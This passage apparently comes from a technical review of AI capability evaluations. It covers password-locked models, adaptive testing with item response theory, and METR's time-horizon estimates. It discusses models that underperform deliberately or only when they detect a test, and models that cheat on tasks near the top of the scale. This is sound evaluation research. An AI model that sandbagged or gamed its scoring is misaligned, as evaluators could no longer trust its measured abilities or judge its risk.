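Without the password, a tester could not tell partial recovery from complete recovery. If a locked model scores 25% without its password and 70% with it, a method that recovers 44% of the gap raises the score to 45%. The tester might reasonably take 45% to be the model's full ability.

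Locked models are also imperfect stand-ins for a system that underperforms deliberately. Researchers trained them to fail in a particular way, and the models in these experiments are small by current standards. A more capable system might underperform only on some tasks or only when it detects a test, and methods that restore a locked model's performance may not work on it. Grafting and fine-tuning also require access to a model's internals or a way to retrain it, which outside evaluators often lack.

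A developer can still use password locks to check its own elicitation methods. One team locks an ability behind a password in a copy of the system under evaluation, and a second team tries to recover the ability without the password. If the second team recovers only half of it, the developer has reason to use a wider safety margin when that team reports that the original system falls below a danger threshold.

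## Trials of adaptive tests on language models

An adaptive test selects each specific task, whereas the designs described so far select only a difficulty level and treat all tasks at that level as interchangeable. In adaptive exams such as the GRE, a student who answers well gets harder questions, and the score depends on which questions the student got right as well as how many. Researchers have tried adaptive tests on language models, mostly with large banks of short questions and less often with the long agent tasks that dangerous capability evaluations need.

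### Item response theory and the adaptive loop

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that a system passes a task is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, and $a$ is the task's discrimination, which sets how sharply it separates weaker systems from stronger ones. This is the earlier success curve without lapses or a floor, with ability as the midpoint and discrimination as the slope, except that $b$ is not the time a person needs. Analysts estimate $a$ and $b$ for each task from the results of many earlier test-takers, which they call calibration.

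Ability and difficulty share one scale, measured in logits. A system passes half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. With a discrimination of 1, it passes 73% of the time when its ability is one logit higher. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every task the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a minimum pass rate to account for lucky guesses.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. The program starts with an ability estimate of zero, the middle of the scale, and asks a question of about that difficulty. After each answer, it updates the estimate with Bayes' rule and calculates how much information each unused question would add. It picks the next question at random from the five that would add the most, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type of question. It stops when the standard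 error of the estimate falls to a set value, such as 0.1 or 0.3, but always asks between 30 and 500 questions.

Suppose the program starts from a normal distribution for ability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every question has a discrimination of 1. A correct answer to a question of difficulty 0 raises the estimate to 0.41, so the next question should have a difficulty of about 0.4. A wrong answer to that question would bring the estimate almost back to 0. The first answer reduces the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.91, so a precise estimate takes many questions.

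A question whose difficulty exactly matches the model's ability adds $a^2/4$ to the total information, where $a$ is the question's discrimination. A standard error of 0.3 requires a total of $1/0.3^2$, or 11.1. That takes about 44 matched questions with a discrimination of 1, but only 11 with a discrimination of 2. Choosing questions that discriminate well can save as many questions as choosing ones of the right difficulty, but the tester needs calibration data to identify them.

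### Savings on large question banks

In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on 2,815 multiple-choice medical questions calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students in China. The adaptive test stopped at a standard error of 0.3 and used 1.3% of the questions. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to over 120 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

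However, 1.3% of this bank is still about 37 questions, close to the 44 calculated above. The percentage is small because the bank is large. With a discrimination of 1, eight perfectly matched tasks would give a standard error of 0.7 logits, the same precision as the eight-trial staircase at its best.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of adaptive question selection separately from that of the scoring method. They calibrated questions from six benchmarks on 102 models, then followed six other models through their training. As a check, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

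| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, item response scoring | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, item response scoring | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

With ten questions, the scoring method accounts for more of the improvement than the selection, but selection matters more for stability. With 100 questions, it cut the fluctuation between successive versions of a model to about a third. Selection also avoids faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random test of 100 questions from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive test. Testers of dangerous capabilities could screen out broken tasks in the same way, but only after many systems had attempted them.

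A test that stops at a set precision may be less precise than it appears. Li and colleagues calibrated their questions on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 questions, 41 adaptive questions gave a mean error of 0.157 relative to estimates from the full bank, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. But the test stopped at a standard error of 0.1, so the mean error should have been about 0.08. Part of the gap may arise because they used a different formula for the full-bank estimates. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, the mean error was 0.064.

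Partial credit can make each trial more informative. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1, such as quality ratings for summaries. It replaced the pass-or-fail distribution with a normal one whose variance is largest when the expected score is 0.5. When ranking four new models at a time, the test used 2% of the items and put about seven out of eight pairs of models in the right order (a Kendall correlation of 0.75). Choosing the same number of items at random gave a correlation 0.13 lower. This approach might also suit agent tasks that award points for each stage completed. But it saves more work than the calibration takes only after roughly 70 model evaluations on one dataset, and a set of dangerous capability tasks may be out of date by then.

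### Searching for prompts that a model passes half the time

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, come closer to a threshold search with Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that looks for prompts a model passes about half the time. They applied it to four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user. None of these is a dangerous capability, and a higher "ability" in the first means only that the model refuses more reliably.

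To build the scale, nine reference models attempt each prompt 40 times. Wang and colleagues keep a prompt only if at least one of the nine passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, then fit a Rasch model to the results. This leaves 183 to 416 prompts per category. A new model takes an adaptive test on these prompts, with their difficulties held fixed.

If the new model's ability lies outside the range of the nine, a program searches for new prompts. It combines a plain request with a few "skills", which are changes that make the request harder, such as a role-play story or a length limit. It then runs the prompt several times on the new model and computes a reward from the pass rate $\hat p$:

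$$r = 1 - 2\,|\hat p - 0.5|$$

The reward is 1 for a prompt that the model passes half the time and 0 for one that it always passes or always fails. The program favours requests and skills that have earned high rewards. It tends to add skills when prompts are too easy and use fewer when they are too hard, so the number of skills acts much like the level in a staircase. Once the program has found about 50 suitable prompts, the nine reference models attempt each one 40 times to place the prompts on the existing scale.

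Wang and colleagues tested the search on the reference models themselves. It gave stronger models harder prompts, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The scale was much less accurate for individual prompts. The typical gap between predicted and observed pass rates was 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and category, whereas chance alone would produce only about 8 points over 40 trials.

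A prompt that a system passes 50% of the time is different from a 50% threshold, which is the difficulty at which the system passes half of the tasks. A system can pass half of all four-hour tasks by passing some of them every time and the others never. No single task would then have a pass rate near 50%, so a search for such tasks would find nothing, even at the right difficulty. Most of the agent tasks that Sediqin and colleagues repeated came fairly close to this pattern. For long tasks, a tester should therefore look for the threshold rather than for individual tasks with a 50% pass rate.

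The method was least reliable for models outside the reference range. Wang and colleagues tested five models from families not represented among the nine reference models. Within the range, the adaptive estimate differed from the estimate based on all prompts by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average. Outside it, the difference was 0.38 to 0.74 logits in three of the four categories. In the fourth, it was only 0.09, but the one model outside the range was close to its edge.

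New prompts did not always resolve uncertainty about a model's ability. Wang and colleagues estimated Phi-4-reasoning-plus's ability to resist pressure from a user at 2.96 logits when they combined the new prompts with all the old ones, but at 2.35 when they used only the old prompts from the adaptive test. The reported standard errors, 0.02 and 0.04, were far smaller than the gap between the estimates because they were calculated as if the prompts' difficulties were known exactly.

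Placing 50 new prompts on the scale takes $50\times9\times40=18{,}000$ runs of the reference models. This may be affordable for short chat prompts, but at \$10 a run, the average cost of AISI's cyber tasks, it would come to \$180,000.

### Adaptive selection for coding agents

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive selection to agents that find and repair software vulnerabilities. An agent passes a task only if its repair blocks every test attack and keeps the software working. The study tested nine models with two scaffolds each and estimated a separate ability for each of the 18 combinations. The best combination passed 28% of the 353 tasks.

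AI agents created the tasks for about $0.64 each. After each batch, the program looked for ability levels that many of the tested agents had but about which the existing tasks gave little information. It then requested tasks of matching difficulty. Starting from 150 tasks, this adaptive method needed 94 more accepted tasks to reduce the largest information gap to 30% of its starting size. From the same 150 tasks, random task creation needed 178 more and one-shot creation needed 196.

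These figures measure the work of building a task pool, not the number of trials needed to test a new agent. They also rely on the program's own measure of information, so they are not independent evidence that the ability estimates were right.

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues measured the savings for new agents by calibrating the tasks using six of the models, then testing the other three with both scaffolds. Every test began with the same 20 tasks. The table shows the typical error relative to the estimate from all 353 tasks.

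| Measure | Adaptive selection | Random selection | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after 100 tasks | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| Error after 200 tasks | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.145 |
| Tasks needed for an error of 0.15 | 140 | 181 | 194 |

Adaptive selection needed 23% fewer tasks than random selection, but it still needed 140. The experiment gives no evidence about tests with fewer than 20 tasks.

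Testers who are short of hard tasks may want to know whether AI agents can write them to order. Luo and colleagues created 30 sets of tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version, and ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on every task. It passed 44% of trials on the easy versions, 27% on the medium and 13% on the hard. The results followed the intended order in 73% of the sets, and the exceptions may only reflect the small number of trials. Even if every set had exactly the average pass rates, the numbers of passes would be in order only about 66% of the time, counting ties as correct. The difficulty settings therefore work on average, but five trials per task are too few to show how well they work for a single task.

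Automatic scoring also produced some false successes. A security expert reviewed 100 repairs that had passed the tests and judged eight incomplete.

The Agent-Testing Agent, a system from August 2025, adjusts the difficulty of its tests over three rounds. Even with perfect bisection, three pass-or-fail results can distinguish only eight positions on a scale. A search this short may reveal an agent's weaknesses, but it can't measure a threshold precisely.

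### Estimating an average and locating a threshold

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, provide evidence against selecting tasks by difficulty. They collected published results for ten agent benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents on each, and checked how well a subset of the tasks predicted an agent's success rate on the whole benchmark. Six of their methods choose the tasks that look hardest, based on features of the task description or ratings by a language model. Another, Historical Mid-Range, chooses tasks that other agents passed about half the time. When subsets contained a fifth of the tasks, random selection was significantly more accurate overall than each of these seven methods.

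The table shows median results for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Category Partition ignores difficulty and cycles through types of task.

| Selection | Error in the success rate | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Category Partition | 1.8 points | 29 |
| Random | 3.3 points | 27 |
| Historical Mid-Range | 12.6 points | 40 |
| Hardest first, as rated by a language model on several factors | 25.8 points | 53 |

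Selecting hard tasks nearly doubled the number of failures found, which helps a developer who wants to fix an agent. It is less useful when testing for dangerous capabilities, where the rare and important result is usually a pass. The 100 hard tasks also cost more to run ($80) than a random selection ($45).

The large errors are unsurprising because Asgari and colleagues used the raw pass rate on the selected tasks as the estimate. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard tasks, and a system passes 90% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium and 10% of the hard. Its average success rate is 66%. A tester who runs only medium tasks will see a 50% success rate, which underestimates the average by 16 points but correctly places the 50% threshold at medium difficulty. If the benchmark instead had 20 easy, 20 medium and 60 hard tasks, the average would drop to 34% and the threshold would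 stay the same.

The seven methods are not adaptive tests either, because they fix the order of the tasks in advance and do not correct the score for difficulty. An adaptive test that makes this correction can also estimate an average. Li and colleagues estimated accuracy on all of HellaSwag to within 2.0 percentage points from 41 adaptive questions, compared with 2.4 points from 100 random ones. On TruthfulQA, the errors were 2.3 points from 48 adaptive questions and 2.1 from 100 random ones.

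This only partly answers the objection. The correction works only if the difficulty estimates are accurate, whereas a random sample of tasks gives an unbiased average even if those estimates are wrong. A danger threshold may also be defined as an average, such as a 50% success rate on four-hour network intrusions. An adaptive test would favour the four-hour tasks that best separated earlier systems, which may not be typical of four-hour intrusions.

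A tester can avoid this by using the results to set the difficulty level and choosing tasks at random within it. Cycling through task types within the level may work better. Category Partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks and was significantly better than random selection overall. But on a set of competitive programming problems, Asgari and colleagues found a median error of 13.8 points for Category Partition and 4.2 for random selection.

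### Preconditions for dangerous capabilities

Adaptive tests work best when the calibration includes systems about as capable as the one under test. Developers who test for dangerous capabilities often lack such systems, because their newest system may be stronger than any before it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all questions that no calibration model answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the test can't rank them by difficulty.

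More trials on weaker systems hardly help. If the best reference model fails all 40 trials of a task, its true success rate on that task is below about 7% with 95% confidence. On a Rasch scale, the task's difficulty is then at least 2.6 logits above the model's ability, but the gap could just as well be five or ten logits. Even ordinary progress in models makes calibration less accurate. When Li and colleagues calibrated a set of science questions on models released before May 2024, the mean error was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

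Calibrating on people avoids the need for strong reference models and gives difficulty a practical meaning, as in studies of time horizons. But the tasks have to be hard enough. The difficulties in the medical bank that Zheng and colleagues used range only from −1.11 to 1.44. With a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 4 would answer even the hardest question correctly 93% of the time, so the test would provide little information about how far the model's ability exceeded the bank's range. Tasks that are harder for people are also not always harder for models, as the Arabic questions described earlier suggest.

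Adaptive selection also needs more tasks than it uses. Suppose a tester has 21 tasks, three at each of the seven levels from 15 minutes to 16 hours, and the system has the example curve with a two-hour threshold. One trial on every task gives a standard error of about 0.6 doublings. Running only the nine tasks at one, two and four hours gives about 0.7. Good selection therefore saves 12 trials, including the most expensive ones, and loses little precision. But no selection rule can reduce the error below 0.6 doublings without new tasks, because repeated trials on the same task tend to give the same result. Writing three more tasks near the threshold would help more here than improving the selection algorithm.

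The tests in this section usually summarise a system's performance on a benchmark as one ability. Zheng and colleagues checked this assumption on the students' answers and found that one factor dominated, but this may not hold for models. Luo and colleagues compared their method with a version that allows separate strengths for each programming language and type of vulnerability. The two versions ranked the agents almost identically and agreed on 18 of the next 20 tasks to run.

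That is reassuring for software repair, but a stable ranking can hide a dangerous strength in one kind of task. If a system is much better at analysing malware than at breaking into networks, a test centred on its average ability will include few of the hardest malware tasks. The tester therefore needs a separate test for each important kind of task.

Finally, the calibrated difficulties apply only to setups like the one that produced them. A larger token budget helps most on long tasks, so it changes the tasks' relative difficulty, and raising the model's estimated ability cannot account for that change. As with a staircase, the setup therefore has to stay the same throughout the test. Luo and colleagues treat each combination of model and scaffold as a separate test-taker, which at least keeps them from attributing a scaffold's effect to the model.

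The item response models behind these tests also have no lapse rate. One failure caused by a broken tool can therefore sharply lower the ability estimate and lead to easier tasks, as in the Bayesian designs that assume no lapses. If a fault affected every earlier system, calibration can account for it by rating the task as harder, but it cannot correct for a new fault, such as a refusal that earlier systems did not show. The tester should therefore investigate any surprising failure before the program picks the next task.

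## Time horizons estimated from a fixed set of tasks

METR runs every AI model on the same set of tasks, from trivial ones to some that take a professional more than a day, and fits one success curve to all of a model's results to estimate its time horizon. This takes far more trials than a sequential design such as a staircase, but it leaves a complete public record that other researchers can reanalyse. Their work shows how much an estimated threshold can change when the trials stay the same.

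### Tasks, weights and curve

The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as pass or fail. The tasks belong to about 80 families, with one to 20 similar tasks in each. To determine how long a task takes people, METR times paid professionals as they attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no usable time, a researcher estimates one.

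METR first uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. Keeping these tasks separate avoids the upward bias of picking the best setup and measuring it on the same trials. The model then attempts every task in the main set several times. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions gives eight attempts per task as typical, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but broken infrastructure and checks for cheating usually make the process take at least one or two weeks.

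For a task that takes a human time $t$, the fitted success rate is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which equals the earlier slope $k$ per doubling divided by $\ln 2$. The curve has no lapse rate and no floor. Let $S_i$ be the share of attempts at task $i$ that the model passed. The fit picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that maximise

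$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[S_i\ln p(t_i) + (1-S_i)\ln(1-p(t_i))\bigr], \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{size of the task's family}}}$$

A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Because $S_i$ is a share, a task with eight attempts counts no more than a task with one, so repeats can't outweigh new tasks. Setting $p(t)$ to a target rate $q$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon for any success rate:

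$$t_q = h\left(\frac1q-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{50\%} = h, \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is read from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. Doing better on tasks near the 20% horizon can therefore lower the 80% horizon by making the curve shallower, according to a January 2026 note for METR by one of the method's main authors. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The gap between the two numbers may reflect the shallow fitted curve as much as the model's reliability.

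The error bars come from a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws task families from the existing set, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the estimates from many rounds form the interval. The interval accounts for the possibility that METR could have written different tasks, but not for errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

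### A better record with a shorter horizon

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. As a test, it changed the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, the 50% estimate fell to nine hours, while the 80% estimate almost doubled to over two hours.

Both changes come from the slope. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, as the blink does in Wichmann and Hill's example, so the curve is steeper without them. The table reconstructs the two curves from the reported horizons, which imply slopes of about 0.41 and 0.65 per doubling.

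| Human time for the task | 1 min | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real record | 98% | 91% | 81% | 66% | 46% | 37% |
| All tasks under 15 min passed | 99.7% | 97% | 89% | 68% | 37% | 24% |

The curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict a success rate of about 60%. Steepening the curve raises predicted success on tasks shorter than that and lowers it on longer ones, so the 50% point moves from 12 hours to nine. The set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the curve at long task lengths. METR saw a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was then the closest to the upper limit of the task set.

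In a staircase, lapses lower the estimated threshold. Here, failures on easy tasks lower the 80% horizon but raise the 50% horizon. A tester who assumes that elicitation faults always make a system look weaker would therefore get the direction of the error in the 50% horizon wrong.

A mistake in METR's analysis had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened the 80% horizons of nearly all models. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

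The obvious fix is to give the curve a ceiling below 100%. METR tried 99.5%, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This lowers Opus 4.6's horizon only to about 11 hours, perhaps because the model fails easy tasks more often than that.

### Other curves, tasks and software

METR fitted eleven alternatives to its standard curve, including curves with thicker tails, least-squares fits that give extreme results less influence, and isotonic regression. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than the standard curve.

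To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The version that gives all models the same slope predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information, even with 228 tasks. A tester with eight trials should therefore use a slope estimated from earlier systems. For Opus 4.6, the common slope implies a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours.

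Dropping a few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. For most models, the 50% horizon changes by 5% to 10% when METR uses only private tasks, but for Opus 4.6 it falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four long machine-learning tasks account for almost all of that drop. Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of attempts at each, whereas Opus 4.6 passed 86% on one and 100% on the other three.

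Training on those tasks probably does not explain the higher estimate, since Anthropic told METR that it had not used them and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions. The four tasks reward optimisation, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at it. The higher estimate may therefore reflect a real skill, though that skill matters little if the danger lies in another kind of work.

METR also measured how much the testing software affects the estimated horizon when it moved from its own system, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. On the same older set of tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 minutes in Inspect. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. On the newer tasks, the three models tested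 in both systems had almost the same horizons in each. This elicitation noise is small compared with the width of the intervals.

### Errors in the human times

A success curve assumes the tester knows how hard each task is. METR checked this on tasks for which several people had recorded times. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many of the longest tasks have no measured time.

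These errors do not cancel out. Many tasks with very long recorded times are in that group because the recorded time is too high, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. The errors also blur the boundary between tasks the model can and can't do, which makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon too short.

METR tried two corrections. The first capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The second, SIMEX, adds noise to the task lengths and measures how the horizon changes. For each level of added noise, METR created 200 altered datasets, refitted the curve and modelled the average change as $e^{b\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present. Setting $\lambda=-1$ then estimates the horizon without noise.

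For Opus 4.6, this reduces the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on individual datasets ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The table lists the estimates for Opus 4.6, with the values marked "about" calculated from METR's percentages.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
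|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 min counted as passed | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| SIMEX correction | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, SIMEX correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All six estimates of the 50% horizon lie within the reported 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. But five are lower than the headline figure of 12 hours, so a developer should not treat that figure as the middle of the plausible range.

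Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks. METR concedes in its January note that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it paid, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It argues that such errors hardly affect the rate at which horizons grow, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. The errors still matter for a danger threshold, because if the people METR timed took twice as long as the attackers a developer has in mind, every horizon is twice as long as it should be for the developer's purpose.

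### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function $f$ that never falls and has the same shape for every model:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

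Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$. The fitted $f$ is nearly a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 20-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than 3-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR had tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, but these did not predict better than its simpler curves. Sharing one curve lets the data from all 26 models determine its shape. Nguyen and Fithian's two versions of this approach predicted results on held-out task families better than the common-slope logistic curve did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the results for most individual models were too noisy to show a clear difference.

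A flat stretch makes any estimate of a threshold within it less precise. By the earlier information formula, a curve a quarter as steep gives a standard error in doublings four times as large for the same number of trials. A staircase in that stretch would keep moving between 2 and 30 minutes without settling. For the strongest models, though, the new curves nearly coincide with the old one, so the correction would not change the estimates that matter most for danger today. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks beyond the present range could contain another flat stretch, which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

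They also examined how often repeated runs agree. If trials were independent and the fitted success rates were correct, all runs would have the same result for about 60% of model-task pairs. The observed figure was 83%. METR describes the same pattern for GPT-5, whose horizon it estimates at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on roughly a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

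With six runs per task and success rates that follow a beta distribution, those thirds imply a within-task correlation of about 0.7. Other researchers found a similar correlation for agents on different tests. Since these tasks are all of similar length, the agreement can't come from mixing very easy tasks with very hard ones.

### Few tasks near the frontier

Critics have often pointed out that few of the tasks are long enough to challenge a strong model. The Decoder reports a complaint that the test "only covers 14 samples". The whole set then had 170 tasks, so this figure may refer to the 14 that took eight hours or more.

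METR's author largely accepts the criticism. The team had preferred quality to quantity because making and timing tasks was so expensive, and the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was "now becoming a problem". The author also cautions against reading much into a single figure. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author considers the growth trend over several years to be the project's main result, and thinks that trend holds even if the estimates for individual models are far off.

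In Time Horizon 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, only five of the 31 tasks have measured human completion times, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

With only 31 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, even if no two tasks are related. Opus 4.6's fitted curve falls by only about ten points per doubling of task length at its midpoint. An estimate of its horizon from these long tasks alone would therefore have a standard error of about 0.9 doublings.

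The new tasks also changed the estimates, so results are comparable only when they come from the same set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, mainly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### When nothing is too hard

METR estimates a model's time horizon by locating it between the easy tasks the model passes and the hard ones it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks, which left little to limit its horizon from above. Its interval is therefore lopsided, with a lower limit of five hours, 1.3 doublings below the estimate, and an upper limit of 66 hours, about 2.5 doublings above it. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

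The next higher estimate had no usable upper bound. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The result for Mythos was "at least 16 hours".

A horizon estimate above that point would mean little, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the ten hardest tasks each take 16 hours and the slope is known to be 0.4 per doubling. If the model passes a share $s$ of these tasks, extending the curve puts its 50% horizon at $16\times 2^{\ln(s/(1-s))/0.4}$ hours.

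| 16-hour tasks passed, out of ten | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 16 h | 32 h | 69 h | 177 h | 721 h | no upper limit |

One more pass more than doubles the estimate, and later passes multiply it by up to four. How the tester scores a few trials can therefore determine the result. Suppose the model passes eight of the ten tasks but cheats on two of those eight. The estimated horizon is 177 hours if the tester counts the two as passes, 32 hours if the tester counts them as failures, and 107 hours if the tester excludes them, leaving six passes in eight tasks.

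None of the three treatments is clearly right. A successful cheat shows a flaw in the scoring, but not whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have. Leaving it out is neutral only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do, but it probably cheats more when it is stuck. METR flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people review them before deciding the scores. Near the top of the scale, the choice of treatment can matter more than the sampling error, so a tester should report the estimate under each one.

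Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks still leave plenty of room to measure horizons at an 80% success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos's 80% horizon at about four hours, well inside the range of the tasks. But this figure still depends on the slope of a two-parameter curve, so failures on easy tasks affect it strongly. The present tasks cannot be used to measure horizons at much higher success rates. METR's author estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The share of broken tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because otherwise even a perfect model might never reach 99%.

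The same problem can arise when tasks are short. In *no-CoT* evaluations, a model answers without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a task set on which Astra passes nearly every task, and puts the model's 50% horizon somewhere between eight minutes and an hour, a range of almost three doublings.

Testers can restore the upper end by making the model weaker. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, for example, stops agents from finishing many of the long cybersecurity tasks. Under that cap, the 80% horizon at the frontier was roughly two hours, compared with 14 hours when AISI allowed 50 million tokens. The lower figure is easier to measure and to compare between models, but it describes an attacker on a small budget. A developer who compares it directly with a danger threshold will underestimate the risk.

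### Longer tasks and real work

In November 2026, METR published new evaluations of public models on work related to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), also a second-hand account, cites The Information for a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

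Adding longer tasks restores the upper end of the bracket, but their lengths are partly estimates, so a horizon of a week is subject to the errors described above. Results on the open-ended tasks suggest that a single time horizon can't cover both kinds of work. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Companies have begun to publish success rates on their own staff's work, which is not a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures would cross 50% at roughly a little over two hours, far below a working week.

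The type of work explains part of the gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The human times are also not directly comparable, because METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, whereas a company's researchers know their own code and would be quicker. Naam says the estimated difference in speed is as much as tenfold.

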